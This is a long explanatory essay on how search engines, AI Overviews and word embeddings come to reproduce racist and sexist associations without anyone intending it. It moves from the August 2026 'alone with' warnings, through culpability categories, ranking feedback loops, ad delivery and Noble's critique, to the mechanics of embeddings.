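# Racist and sexist associations that algorithms reproduce without intent, and whether intent matters for harm

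## What is a harmful association, and what counts as intent?

Computer systems that learn from human writing, pictures or behaviour can link whole groups of people to crime, danger, sex or low status, even when nobody who built them intended it. Researchers have found such links in search engines, in programs that sort photographs or job applications, and in language models, which generate the text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The links raise technical questions about how they get in and whether anyone can remove them, as well as moral and legal ones. Many people think of racism and sexism as faults of attitude, and so see an unintended insult as little more than a malfunction. Others focus on what happens to the people described, and think the builders' intentions make little difference.

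### The AI Overviews case of August 2026

In August 2026 a Reddit user noticed that Google's AI Overviews, the answers a language model writes above Google's search results, changed sharply depending on the group named in otherwise identical searches. Each search said only that the user was alone with someone from that group. Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, reproduced the effect for the technology site Futurism on 20 August. When they searched "I'm alone with an African", the answer advised them to lock the door, move somewhere safe and call the emergency services if in danger. It added that being alone with another person is a worry only if one feels threatened, but then again suggested that they "call emergency services" or "leave the area". "I'm alone with an Indian" drew similar advice. Drecksler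 (2026), in *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews*, a newsletter summary of Futurism's findings, reports that a search naming a Briton produced a suggestion to offer tea and remark on the weather.

None of these searches contains a question. An older search engine would have matched the words to web pages, but AI Overviews often treat a bare phrase as a conversational message. Mehta (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal*, described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a reply the user took for flirting. To reply this way, a system has to guess the situation behind the words, and "I'm alone with an African" provides very little information besides the other person's group.

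Bhaskar Mitra, who researches information retrieval (the science behind search engines), reports a more controlled comparison in *Reflections on Google’s AI Overview for “am alone with a muslim” query* (2026). After seeing an Instagram post about the query on 20 August, he tried it and got the same kind of warning. When he replaced "muslim" with "christian" or "hindu", the warning did not appear. Other people reported warnings about other religions and identities, and Mitra suggests two reasons for the different results. Search results almost certainly vary by place, time and user. Google may also be sampling from the model's possible answers instead of always choosing the most likely one, in which case the same person could get different answers to the same search.

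A second wave began in France on 23 August, when the comedian Alicia C'est Tout posted a video of two searches. *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (Saliou, 2026) reports that the answer about an Italian was to enjoy the charm but listen to your intuition, while the answer about an Algerian gave police numbers by the second sentence. The newspaper Charente Libre then ran a longer series of searches on AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. *Avec un Marocain, Google conseille la police* (Sébastien A., 2026), on the news site Bladi.net, relayed the results. A search about a woman alone with a Moroccan returned the police number and a helpline for women who have suffered violence, while one about a woman alone with a Spaniard returned a Spanish phrase for proposing a coffee or a beer. The answer about a Nigerian included a warning not to share bank details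 or identity papers, though the search had not mentioned money.

Google replied on X on 20 August that the results "aren't what they should be", that it was working on improvements, and that the inconsistent warnings "aren't unique to any one group". Islam Channel's *I am alone with a Muslim* quotes the reply most fully. According to Drecksler, Google also told Futurism that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. After Futurism contacted the company, searches that named nationalities returned neutral answers, though one about a person from Virginia Beach still returned the warning. The answer about Muslims also changed, to say that being alone with a Muslim is "completely normal, safe". *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026) cites HuffPost's tests, in which the prompts that had caused the outcry no longer gave the old results by 26 August.

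The safety-flag explanation is plausible, and the Virginia Beach result supports it, since no familiar prejudice portrays people from Virginia Beach as dangerous. But the explanation is incomplete. The word "alone" can explain why a warning appeared at all, but it was in every one of these searches, including those that brought up tea and coffee, so it cannot explain why the search about the Algerian produced a warning and the one about the Italian did not.

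### Prejudice from the data, or a deliberate programme?

Most of the press attributed the warnings to prejudice that the model had absorbed from its training text. Hajdari summarised the usual expert account, which is that a model is liable to reproduce a stereotype that recurs often enough in the news archives, forums and social media it learns from, even if nobody programmed it to. Saliou put the same kind of prompt to Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. All three favoured Western nationalities over several African ones, to varying degrees, and all three presented Roma people as dangerous. Her results fit the expert account, because the three companies are unlikely to have planned the same prejudice but have certainly trained their models on much of the same internet text.

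The Media Research Center, a conservative American media watchdog, published the opposite reading on the same day as Futurism. Its staff had received advice to call 911 about being alone with a Christian or a white person. *Call 911?* (Pariseau, 2026) described "apparently racist and anti-Christian programming", and the Center's vice-president, Dan Schneider, accused Google of "DEI-ing Google Search—again". DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, the policies that American conservatives accuse of favouring minorities.

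The "again" probably refers to 2024, when Google's image generator produced Black Nazis. GZERO Media's *AI doesn't understand race or history* explained that Google had tried to make sure pictures of doctors would include Black doctors, and that the measure affected other images too. The charge is therefore not absurd on its face, since Google had deliberately steered results by race before, though it had not intended the notorious result. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, a commentary on the 2024 incident, conceded that outsiders may never know how far it was "accidental versus intentional, informed versus ignorant, dysfunction versus design".

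Could both camps have been looking at noise? To some extent, yes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the system attached a warning to three in ten "alone" searches at random, whatever the group. Someone who tried "Muslim" once and "Christian" once would get a warning for exactly one of them 42 times in a hundred, and the contrast would point each way equally often. With thousands of people trying, both camps would collect genuine screenshots of bias against the group they cared about. (Some screenshots may not be genuine. In *AI Overviews: About last week*, its account of an earlier round of odd answers in May 2024, Google complained of a very large number of fakes.)

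Random noise does not explain everything, however. The broadest test came from the Italian fact-checking site Facta, whose staff entered the phrase in Italian with about 45 nationalities on 26 and 27 August. *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) reported an identical emergency message for five of them: Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian and Albanian. There was no warning for Indians or Chinese, although there had been in English. Moroccans and Algerians had already stood out in the French tests. If the five warnings had fallen at random among 45 nationalities, the chance of both groups receiving one would be about one in a hundred. When the testers reversed the sexes and wrote as a man alone with a woman, the warning disappeared for every nationality except Albanian, so the system seems to have associated danger with men of certain origins more than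 with the origins themselves.

Facta also found that "Christian" was the only religious term it tried that brought a warning, while "Muslim", "Buddhist" and "Hindu" did not. "White person" brought a warning too, but "black person" did not. Facta's testers, who had no stake in the matter, thus confirmed the pattern the Media Research Center had reported, which was the reverse of what Mitra had seen in English a few days before. Common prejudice absorbed by the model would not explain why it warned about Christians but not Muslims, and deliberate programming by Google against white people and Christians would not explain why it warned about Palestinians and Nigerians while reassuring users about Germans and Norwegians.

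Google may have trained or patched its model to be careful about the groups for which people most expect prejudice, but left an oversensitive safety trigger that still reacted to words nobody had thought to protect. That would explain some of these inconsistencies. The rewritten answer about Muslims shows that at least some repair of this kind took place. But the Center reported its warnings on 20 August, before most of the outcry, so repairs made in response to the outcry cannot be the whole explanation. To separate a stable skew from chance, a tester would have to run each search many times, from one place, within a few hours, and compare the rates. Even then, the answers on the screen would not show whether the skew came from the training text, from an instruction somebody wrote, or from a conflict between the two. That depends on how Google built the system.

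### Association, stereotype and two kinds of harm

An association is a learned or computed link that makes a system more likely to produce one word, image or judgement when somebody mentions a given group. Most associations are harmless and many are useful. When Charente Libre's testers typed that they were alone with a Corsican, AI Mode suggested they might mean a Cursinu, a Corsican breed of dog. This association links the word "Corsican" to a dog but attributes nothing to Corsicans.

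The warning about bank details does attribute something, because it applies the familiar figure of the Nigerian fraudster to a particular man when the system had no information about him beyond his nationality. This is a stereotype, a generalisation about a social group that someone or something applies to its members regardless of the individual. Stereotypes can be flattering, like that of the charming Italian. They can also have some statistical basis and still be stereotypes, because their defining feature is the step from the group to the individual.

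Associations cause harm in two main ways. One is representational harm, which comes from how a group is depicted, for example as criminal or servile. If the August warnings did harm, it was of this kind. They depicted Algerian or Muslim men as people whose mere presence is reason to have the police number ready, and they appeared at the top of Google's results page, one of the most familiar pages on the web. Safiya Noble, an information scholar, had made the same complaint about Google's ordinary search results years before language models wrote any of them.

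Allocative harm is the withholding of a job, a loan or some other good from members of a group. The AI Overviews didn't deny anyone a flat, but if a letting agent asked a language model to rank prospective tenants, and the same link between "Algerian" and danger pushed Algerian applicants down the list, they would suffer a measurable loss. Allocative harm is easier to measure than representational harm, and researchers have studied it more. Representational harm is harder to identify partly because it affects a group through what other people think of its members. The Moroccan man, for example, may never see the search his neighbour made about him.

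### Four states of mind

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962 distinguishes four levels of culpability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. These apply well to software, though people who argue about whether an algorithm's racism was "intentional" usually consider only two options, deliberate or accidental.

Someone acts with purpose when they aim at the result. For example, a landlord has his programmer hide vacant flats from users with Arabic names because he does not want them as tenants. This is intent in the strict sense, and it is the only one of the four that should be called intent.

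Knowledge is being practically certain of a result without aiming at it. Suppose a firm tests its CV filter and learns that the filter rejects nearly everyone with a career gap, most of them mothers. The firm has nothing against mothers, but it uses the filter anyway because it wants to hire faster. One way to tell knowledge from purpose is to imagine that the result doesn't happen. The landlord's plan would have failed if Arab tenants had moved in anyway, whereas the firm would be content to find that it had hired some mothers.

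A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it without good reason. For example, a manager is reckless if a tester warns that a new moderation program might delete harmless posts written in African American dialect, and the manager releases it unchecked to meet a deadline. A negligent person is unaware of the risk but should have been aware of it. Engineers are negligent if they test a face-unlocking camera only on their own pale-skinned team and never consider that people with other skin tones will buy the phone. Someone who tests carefully for every problem a sensible person would foresee, but misses one that nobody could have foreseen, fits none of the four categories.

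The Media Research Center alleges that the bias was on purpose. The competing explanation, that the model absorbed prejudice from data, is often offered as an excuse, but it rules out only purpose. A company could still have let the prejudice through knowingly, recklessly, negligently or through no fault at all.

Even careful records use the two-way division. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, has an entry on a 2012 French lawsuit in which anti-racist and Jewish student groups accused Google's search engine of producing antisemitic results. The entry lists the intent as "unintentional", under a heading for whether the outcome of pursuing a goal was expected or unexpected. That scheme puts the landlord and the hiring firm in the same category, since both expected what happened.

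The same output can be intended as a safety message but not as a slur, because intent depends on how the result is described. Google presumably meant its search engine to offer emergency numbers to a frightened person, but it has disowned the way the warnings fell across groups. Which of the four states of mind applies can also change while the output stays the same. In May 2024 Google acknowledged that AI Overviews had produced "odd and erroneous" answers, which shows it knew the product could go wrong but hardly that it knew of this particular fault. Facta's testers were still getting warnings about Moroccans in Italian six days after Google's admission of 20 August 2026. Perhaps nobody at Google had checked Italian, but by then the company knew about the risk.

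### Harmed, wronged, to blame, liable

"Was it racist if nobody meant it?" combines at least four questions, and a person can answer yes to one and no to another without contradiction.

Someone has been harmed if they are worse off, in safety, income, standing or peace of mind, than they would otherwise have been. Observation and experiment can show whether this has happened, at least in principle, and the intentions of the engineers who built the algorithm are not part of the evidence.

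Whether someone was wronged depends on what people owe one another, and harms and wrongs often occur separately. A baker who opens a better shop across the street from another baker harms him without wronging him. A clerk who secretly reads a stranger's letters wrongs her even if she never finds out and is not harmed. A Moroccan man might have grounds to complain that the August warning on the second pattern treated him as a threat because of his nationality, even if his neighbour laughed it off. Theories of discrimination disagree about whether such a complaint requires that somebody held him in contempt.

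The four states of mind matter most when assigning blame. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has harmed her patient, but it would be unjust to blame her. It is also hard to decide whom to blame when a company, its engineers, the people who wrote the training text and the owners of the cited web pages have all contributed to one sentence. In July 2026 users compared the AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and the same question about a black doctor, and complained about the difference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reports that Google pointed to the websites from which the answer drew. The words may well have come from those websites, but it does not follow that the websites are to blame for Google's choice to put an answer made from them at the top of the page.

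Liability depends on the law of each place. Lawmakers can require intent, require only carelessness, or hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took every care. American disparate-impact law, for example, covers some neutral practices that nobody adopted in order to discriminate. People can therefore be liable without being to blame, and someone who acts maliciously may not be liable at all. That Privacy Guy's blog post *I asked Google's AI who threatens the world* reports that a German court treated an AI Overview containing false claims about two publishers as Google's own content. That finding settles whose words they were in law, but not whether anyone at Google meant them.

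## How do search engines come to return racist and sexist results?

Search engines returned racist and sexist results long before the AI Overviews of August 2026. On a traditional results page, outsiders write the web pages and advertisements, and the search company decides which to show and in what order. Few people look far down the list, so the order largely determines what they see. A company can produce a harmful order just by counting things that look innocent.

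### Links and clicks

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, based their ranking method, PageRank, on the way scholars judge a paper by how many others cite it. The law professor Grimmelmann (2009) explains in *The Google Dilemma* that a link works as a vote, and votes from pages with many votes count for more. In the usual formula, each page splits its score equally among the pages it links to, and its score is the sum of the shares it receives plus a small fixed amount. Every score depends on other scores, so Google has to calculate them all together.

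Link-based ranking ignores why people link to a page. A newspaper that links to a neo-Nazi site to expose it helps the site rank higher. Noble (2018) raises the same problem in *Algorithms of Oppression* with scholarly citations, which count equally whether the citing author accepts or rejects the work.

Google still uses PageRank. In its ruling on how to remedy Google's search monopoly, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) described it as an input to Google's quality score for each page. The court also described Navboost, a system that draws on how often users clicked a page after a particular query. Google trains it on 13 months of queries and clicks from users worldwide, according to passages of the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025).

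People can click only on results they notice, so clicks are less fair as evidence than they seem. They seem fairer than links because anyone who searches can click, whereas only people who write web pages can link. *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) sets out the standard assumption that a user clicks on a result if and only if they notice it and find it relevant. The chance of a click is then the chance that users notice that position multiplied by the chance that they find the page relevant. Researchers commonly assume that the chance of noticing position k is proportional to 1/k^β, where a larger β means that attention drops more steeply.

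Suppose 55% of the people who search for a group's name prefer page A and 45% prefer page B, and the first position gets three times the attention of the second (a β of about 1.6). If A is first, the ratio of its clicks to B's is 3 × 55 to 45, so A gets about 79% of the clicks, which exaggerates users' slight preference for it. If B is first, the ratio of its clicks to A's is 3 × 45 to 55, so B gets about 71%, although most users prefer A. A system that ranks these two pages by raw clicks will therefore keep whichever order it started with, as it would whenever the first position gets more than 55/45, or about 1.2, times the attention of the second. If B is a hate site, it can stay in first place with only minority support, and the click records will make it seem that the public wanted it there.

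More general models behave similarly. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (2019) finds that several rankings can each sustain themselves, especially when position strongly affects attention. In *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023), a system that uses popularity as a stand-in for quality can settle on promoting worse items over better ones, even though users are more likely to choose the better ones. But in the model of *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), an early lead keeps growing only if users favour the top ranks strongly enough.

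Engineers can correct for position by dividing each page's clicks by the attention its position received. In the example, dividing 165 by 3 and 45 by 1 recovers the original 55 and 45. Google's engineers know about the problem, but Google does not publish how much it corrects for position, so outsiders can't tell how much of a particular ranking comes from this loop.

### Autocomplete

Autocomplete suggests searches as a user types, drawing on what earlier users typed. For *Why do white people have thin lips* (2013), the linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts typed the beginnings of questions into Google, such as "why do black" and "should jews", and collected 2,690 suggested questions about 12 social groups. They sorted the questions by the quality each one attributed to the group. Questions about Muslims and Jewish people often concerned their appearance or behaviour, while questions about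 white people often concerned their sexual attitudes. *In the press* (Baker, 2013) listed men, Black people and gay people as the groups with the most negative stereotypes.

That list includes men, which means that hostile suggestions did not simply follow social disadvantage. The numbers are counts of suggestions, not searchers, so ten hostile suggestions about one group and five about another do not show that twice as many people hold hostile views of the first. Because the researchers couldn't see Google's records, they inferred from the suggestions that people had typed these questions relatively often.

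The researchers also suspected a loop like the one with clicks. In a passage quoted in HuffPost's *Google Instant Perpetuates Stereotypes, Study Finds*, they thought users would probably click on frequent questions more often, which would keep those questions among the suggestions. Someone who meant to type a milder question may pick the suggested one to save effort, which gives Google one more record of the harsher wording.

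The Mail Online covered the study under a heading that asked whether Google was making people racist. In *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), a post for the linguistics research centre CASS, Potts objected that this reversed their conclusion that "users may have made Google racist". She and Baker had not tested how the suggestions affected readers, a question that later experiments with image search took up. The post also cited the blogger Nic Subtirelu, who had followed the links under a suggested question about Black people's lips and found mostly earnest explanations from evolutionary biology. Across the suggested searches he tried, he also found some white supremacist pseudo-science. An ugly question may therefore lead to a page that corrects it, though many people will see the suggestion without opening a page.

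### Advertisements that suggested an arrest

Google selects advertisements separately from the other search results. An advertiser gives Google search terms to match, one or more versions of its text, and a bid, which is the amount it will pay if somebody clicks. Google holds an auction for each search and usually puts the highest bidder's advertisement first. If there are several versions of the text, Google first treats them as equally likely to attract clicks, then increasingly shows the version that users click most.

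Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, found that a search for her own name produced an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records, and its database had no arrest record for her. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) tested whether this was a pattern. She took first names given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies and found 2,184 people online with those names. Among the people whose photographs she could find, 88% of those with Black-associated names were Black and 96% of those with white-associated names were white. In September and October 2012, she searched for every full name on Google.com and on the news site Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the advertisements.

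| | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Full names searched | 835 | 1,349 |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Reuters.com | 488 | 638 |
| Of these, ads suggesting arrest | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Instant Checkmate ads on Google.com | 366 | 66 |
| Of these, ads suggesting arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

A gap as large as the one on Reuters.com would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times, and one as large as the gap on Google.com less than once in a hundred. Sweeney's main comparison covers only searches where an Instant Checkmate advertisement appeared. The difference in how often these advertisements appeared on Google.com was much bigger, with about 44 for every hundred Black-associated names and only 5 for every hundred white-associated ones. For advertisements that suggested an arrest, the rates were about 40 and 4. Some of this gap may come from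 her sample, since the people with white-associated names had a larger presence on the web on average.

The wording of the advertisements did not match actual arrest records. Instant Checkmate's database listed arrest records for women named Jill Foley, Jill Schneider and Jill James, but searches for these names produced neutral wording. Some names were also exceptions to the racial pattern. "Dustin", a white-associated name, drew the word "arrest" in 81% of its Instant Checkmate advertisements on Reuters.com, while "Imani", a Black-associated name, drew neutral text in 75%.

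Sweeney showed the disparity for one advertiser over one month, but did not establish its cause. Instant Checkmate might have supplied harsher ad texts for Black-associated names. Its founders told her that they had given Google the same texts for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If that is true, the likely cause is users' clicks, because people may have clicked on "Arrested?" more often when searching for someone named Latanya than for someone named Jill. The disparity would then have come from the public's suspicions and a rule that favored ads with more clicks, even if nobody at either company intended it.

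Clicks could explain the pattern only if Google combined them across many people with similar first names, because very few people search for any one Latanya Farrell. Sweeney could not see whether Google did this. She also raised the possibility that Google's system for fast ad delivery favoured ad texts it had already loaded.

### Organised manipulation and the search for "Jew"

Some people shape search results on purpose, unlike those described so far, whose links and clicks did so unintentionally. In 2001 a student, Adam Mathes, noticed that a friend's home page came first on Google for "Internet rockstar" because other people had used the phrase in the text of their links, although it appeared nowhere on the page. Mathes asked his readers to link to another friend's page with the words "talentless hack", and within weeks it came first for that phrase. He called the technique Googlebombing.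 In 2003 many Democrats used it to attach "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography.

In March 2004, Google's first result for "Jew" was Jew Watch, an antisemitic site. Jewish Journal's *Googling Anti-Semitism* (2004) reported that Google had ranked it above more than 1.72 million other pages. Some people suspected Jew Watch of Googlebombing, according to Techdirt (2020). Google later attributed the ranking to antisemites' frequent use of the word "Jew". Writers who aren't hostile may prefer "Jewish" or "Jewish people", in which case a search for "Jew" would favour hostile pages even if nobody manipulated the results.

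David Krane, a Google spokesman, told the newspaper that "Google merely reflects what is on the Web" and would not move the site by hand, though he promised to alert its engineers. In April, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Can't Control its Own Engine* (2004) quoted a Google representative as saying that the results "essentially reflect the popular opinion of the Web" and that the company was "not able to make any manual changes". Meanwhile, a Jewish activist asked people to link the word to a Wikipedia article instead. Neo-Nazi sites responded by organising links to the original site, but the Wikipedia article eventually ranked above it.

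By 14 April Google had added a notice to the results. *Googling Jew, Christian, Muslim* (cmackie, 2004) describes how the notice linked to a page headed "Offensive Search Results", where Google said it too was "disturbed" and apologised for the upsetting experience. The Anti-Defamation League, an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, asked Google to consider changing its ranking system, but told the public that the result was clearly not intentional. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that Jew Watch had dropped out of the results for "Jew", but Noble still found antisemitic sites in those results in 2012.

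The League was probably right that nobody at Google wanted Jew Watch at the top, but the statement that Google was unable to change its results is hard to believe. Researchers at Harvard had concluded in 2002 that Google was already leaving neo-Nazi sites out of its results where local law required it. That same year, the PageRank of Search King, an Oklahoma company that some observers accused of trading links to raise its clients' rankings, fell overnight from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale. Search King sued. According to Grimmelmann's summary, Google admitted nothing but argued that if it had adjusted the score by hand, it would have had good reason.

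Leaving Jew Watch in the search results was therefore a policy. Google may have been negligent or blameless before the complaints arrived, but afterward it knew what its method was producing and kept using it. In its notice, Google responded to the accusation that it shared the site's views, but did not explain why it preferred this result to changing the rules.

Grimmelmann rejects the excuse that "the computers did it", because Google's programmers chose what the computers would count. But he does not conclude that Google should have removed the site. He argues that every ranking puts some pages above others, and that critics who call one ranking irresponsible need to say what a responsible one would be.

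Google used a similar notice in 2009, when an image search for Michelle Obama returned a picture that depicted her as a monkey. The Independent's *Google explains racist, anti-Semitic search results* (2009) reported that Google called search engines "a reflection of the content and information that is available on the Internet" and said that neither its employees' beliefs nor public opinion affected the results. Five years earlier, Google had said the results reflected popular opinion. Perhaps Google meant that people could influence the results by linking but not by complaining. Even so, the two statements differ on what the results reflect, and a ranking can reflect both the web and public opinion poorly if a determined group organises its links or a page's early lead reinforces itself.

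### Noble's case against the mirror

Noble's book is the fullest attack on this defence. In 2009 a friend told her to search Google for "black girls" and see what happened. In spring 2011 she tried it again while looking for things her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins might enjoy, and got a page full of pornography. She recorded the first page of results on 18 September 2011. The query contained no sexual word, and her search history, which was full of Black feminist texts, had not improved the results.

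Noble then turns to how Google makes money. As graduate students, Brin and Page warned that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", and Google later became such a company. Businesses bid for keywords, and a separate search engine optimisation industry sells changes to websites and their links that raise them in the unpaid results. Pornographers had money to spend on the words "black girls" that Black girls themselves did not have. In Noble's view, the results therefore show who can profit from a group's name. The results also carry authority with users, 73% of whom said in a 2012 Pew Research Center survey that most or all of what they found was accurate and trustworthy. In the same survey, 62% of search users did not know that paid and unpaid results were different.

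In October 2013 the United Nations launched an advertising campaign that printed real Google search suggestions over the mouths of women. For "women should", they included "stay at home" and "be slaves". The campaign was meant to condemn sexism, but Noble objects that it blamed users and excused the search engine. She argues that popularity does not explain why users got pornography without typing "porn". Google's filtering in Germany and France showed that it could change results when it had to. Noble also asks how a minority could ever control the way it appears, even in searches for its own name, if the majority rules. By August 2012 Google had updated its algorithm and pornography no longer led the results for "black girls", which shows that the earlier results could be changed.

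Noble explains Google's degrading results about Black women by arguing that "racism and sexism are profitable". A company can earn money from such results without wanting to degrade anyone, and Noble holds Google responsible because it controls the ranking. She quotes George Lipsitz, a scholar of Black studies, who warns that people who define social life as "conscious and deliberate individual activities" will recognise only personal hostility as racism and miss what institutions do. In the terms of the Model Penal Code, her charge does not require purpose; it is one of negligence, recklessness or knowledge, depending on what Google's staff had noticed at the time.

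### How strong is her evidence?

Noble openly relies on a handful of searches that she chose because the results were offensive. She calls the searches illustrative and the book a snapshot of 2009 to 2015, and she argues that close reading can explain the social conditions behind a result, which numbers alone would not do. That is a fair reply to anyone who wanted a survey, and one saved page is enough to prove that Google returned pornography for "black girls".

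The pornographic results for "black girls" are not enough to prove that race was the reason. If "girls" with almost any adjective had brought up pornography in 2011, the results would be evidence of sexism but weaker evidence of racism. To separate the two, a researcher would have to run the same search for many different groups, as Sweeney did with names. Noble compares a few searches, including the suggestions for "why are black women so" and "why are white women so", but not systematically.

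Her account of how money affects results is weaker. She writes that Google's advertising algorithm influences results that do not look like advertising. But advertisers bid in an auction for advertising space. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes Google as scoring web pages using links, clicks, the pages' content and models that find patterns in such data, and does not mention payment. The court was describing the system of recent years, not that of 2011. A more modest version of her claim does not depend on advertising influencing other results. Pornographers could pay optimisers to raise their sites without paying Google, and Google's own methods would then favour whoever had the most money and skill to devote to a search phrase.

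Her argument about the missing word "porn" is not decisive either. If most of the people who typed "black girls" wanted pornography and clicked on it, a system that learned from clicks would supply it whether or not they used a sexual word. That possibility rescues only part of the mirror defence. The results would then have reflected the people who typed those two words, who may have included few Black girls, and position bias could still have exaggerated their preferences. (The book also contains slips. It dates Google's statement about the word "Jew" to 2011, seven years after people were quoting it.)

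### What Google changed

Google's attitude to changing its results had shifted by December 2016, when The Guardian drew attention to several of its autocomplete suggestions. According to The Forward's *Google Yanks ‘Are Jews Evil?’ Search Suggestion*, the company removed "are Jews evil" and some offensive suggestions about women within days, but left "are Muslims bad", which the Guardian article had also mentioned. A spokesperson again said that search results reflect content across the web.

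A week later, people complained that neo-Nazi sites appeared in the results for questions about the Holocaust. Google told Fortune (2016) that it did not endorse such views and removed content only in very limited cases, such as illegal material. By 20 December, Roberts (2016) had reported in *Google Demotes Holocaust Denial and Hate Sites in Update to Algorithm* that Google had changed the ranking method itself. This was close to what Krane had promised in 2004. Google could still say that it was not selecting pages by hand, but it had decided that some kinds of page were bad answers however well they scored on the old measures.

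Companies tend to make such repairs where there has been publicity, as the surviving suggestion about Muslims shows. The repairs may also leave a company's other products unchanged. Because most research on autocomplete has examined Google's main search engine, *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) studied YouTube, which Google also owns. In August 2026, the Italian fact-checkers at Facta were still finding different warnings for different nationalities in Google's newest search product.

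The older ranking methods still matter now that search engines show AI Overviews. According to the 2025 court ruling, chatbots now look up web pages and use them to write their answers, a practice known as grounding. A page that rose in the rankings through organised linking or self-reinforcing clicks can therefore become a source for a generated answer, where its claims mix with what the language model learned from its training text.

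## How do machine learning models pick up associations from data?

A language model consists of numbers, often billions of them. These start out random, and a training program adjusts them until the model is good at some simple task, such as guessing the next word of a text. The model does not keep its training text as pages to look up, so an offensive answer often has no author, unlike an offensive page returned by a search engine. Nobody writes an entry for "nurse" or "Algerian". Word embeddings, an older and much simpler technique, show how such words acquire associations anyway.

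### Words as lists of numbers

A word embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and a program computes it from the words that appear nearby. Suppose a program reads some text and counts how often four words appear close to "care" and close to "machine". These counts are invented:

| | Near "care" | Near "machine" |
|---|---|---|
| she | 4 | 3 |
| he | 3 | 4 |
| nurse | 12 | 5 |
| engineer | 5 | 12 |

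Each row gives a point on a graph, and one can draw an arrow to it from the origin. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds the results and divides by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(nurse, she) = (12 × 4 + 5 × 3) / (13 × 5) = 63/65 ≈ 0.97

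cos(nurse, he) = (12 × 3 + 5 × 4) / (13 × 5) = 56/65 ≈ 0.86

"Engineer" is instead closer to "he". Dividing by the vectors' lengths removes the effect of how common a word is, so the result depends only on the balance between the two contexts.

The program in this example put "nurse" close to "she" because both appear more often near "care". It never checked whether the two words appeared next to each other. This indirect method can work better than counting direct pairings. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, point out that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", since writers tend to leave common assumptions unsaid. Counting only those phrases would suggest that nurses are usually men, but the embedding studied in the paper placed "nurse" closer to the female words.

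Real embeddings use far more than two contexts, and they correct for chance. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual starting point as the ratio P(i,j) / (P(i)P(j)), where P(i,j) is the probability that words i and j appear together, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. A ratio of 3 means that the words appear together three times as often as they would by chance. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each word would have 100,000 such figures, which the program compresses into perhaps 300 numbers.

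The program word2vec learns a set of numbers for each word without building the full table. In its skip-gram version, which *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) introduced, the program goes through a text and uses each word's numbers to predict the words around it. After each prediction, it adjusts the numbers slightly to make the real neighbours more probable. "Nurse" and "midwife" share many neighbours, so they need to yield nearly the same predictions, and the simplest way to do that is to have nearly the same numbers. This is why the sets of numbers, or vectors, of words with similar contexts "converge to each other", as *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) puts it.

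### What researchers found in embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in a word2vec embedding of 3 million words and phrases, even though it was computed from Google News articles written by professional journalists. They placed occupations on a line running from "she" to "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest "she", and maestro, skipper and protege were nearest "he". The researchers also asked American crowd workers how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The positions on the line had a correlation of 0.51 with the workers' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank.

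The study became famous for its analogies. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to the numbers for "queen". Doing the same with "computer programmer" gave "homemaker". The researchers also had a program generate 150 pairs of words that differed in the way "she" differs from "he", and ten people rated each pair. At least half of them judged the pair appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen and king, and stereotyped in 29, such as nurse and surgeon.

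The famous analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker" is poor evidence of bias in word embeddings. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) showed that the standard software excludes any word in the question from its answers, so it could not answer "computer programmer". Without this restriction, it gave that answer, and it likewise matched "doctor" with "doctor". Nissim and colleagues still accept that embeddings contain human biases. Their correction does not affect the ranking of occupations between "she" and "he", which does not depend on the restriction.

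A better test came from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how readily people pair one group of concepts with another. Their version, the Word Embedding Association Test, gives each word w a score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

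If A contains only "she" and B only "he", the invented counts above give "nurse" a score of about 0.11 and "engineer" a score of −0.11. The test then compares two sets of target words, X and Y:

effect size = (mean s of the words in X − mean s of the words in Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y)

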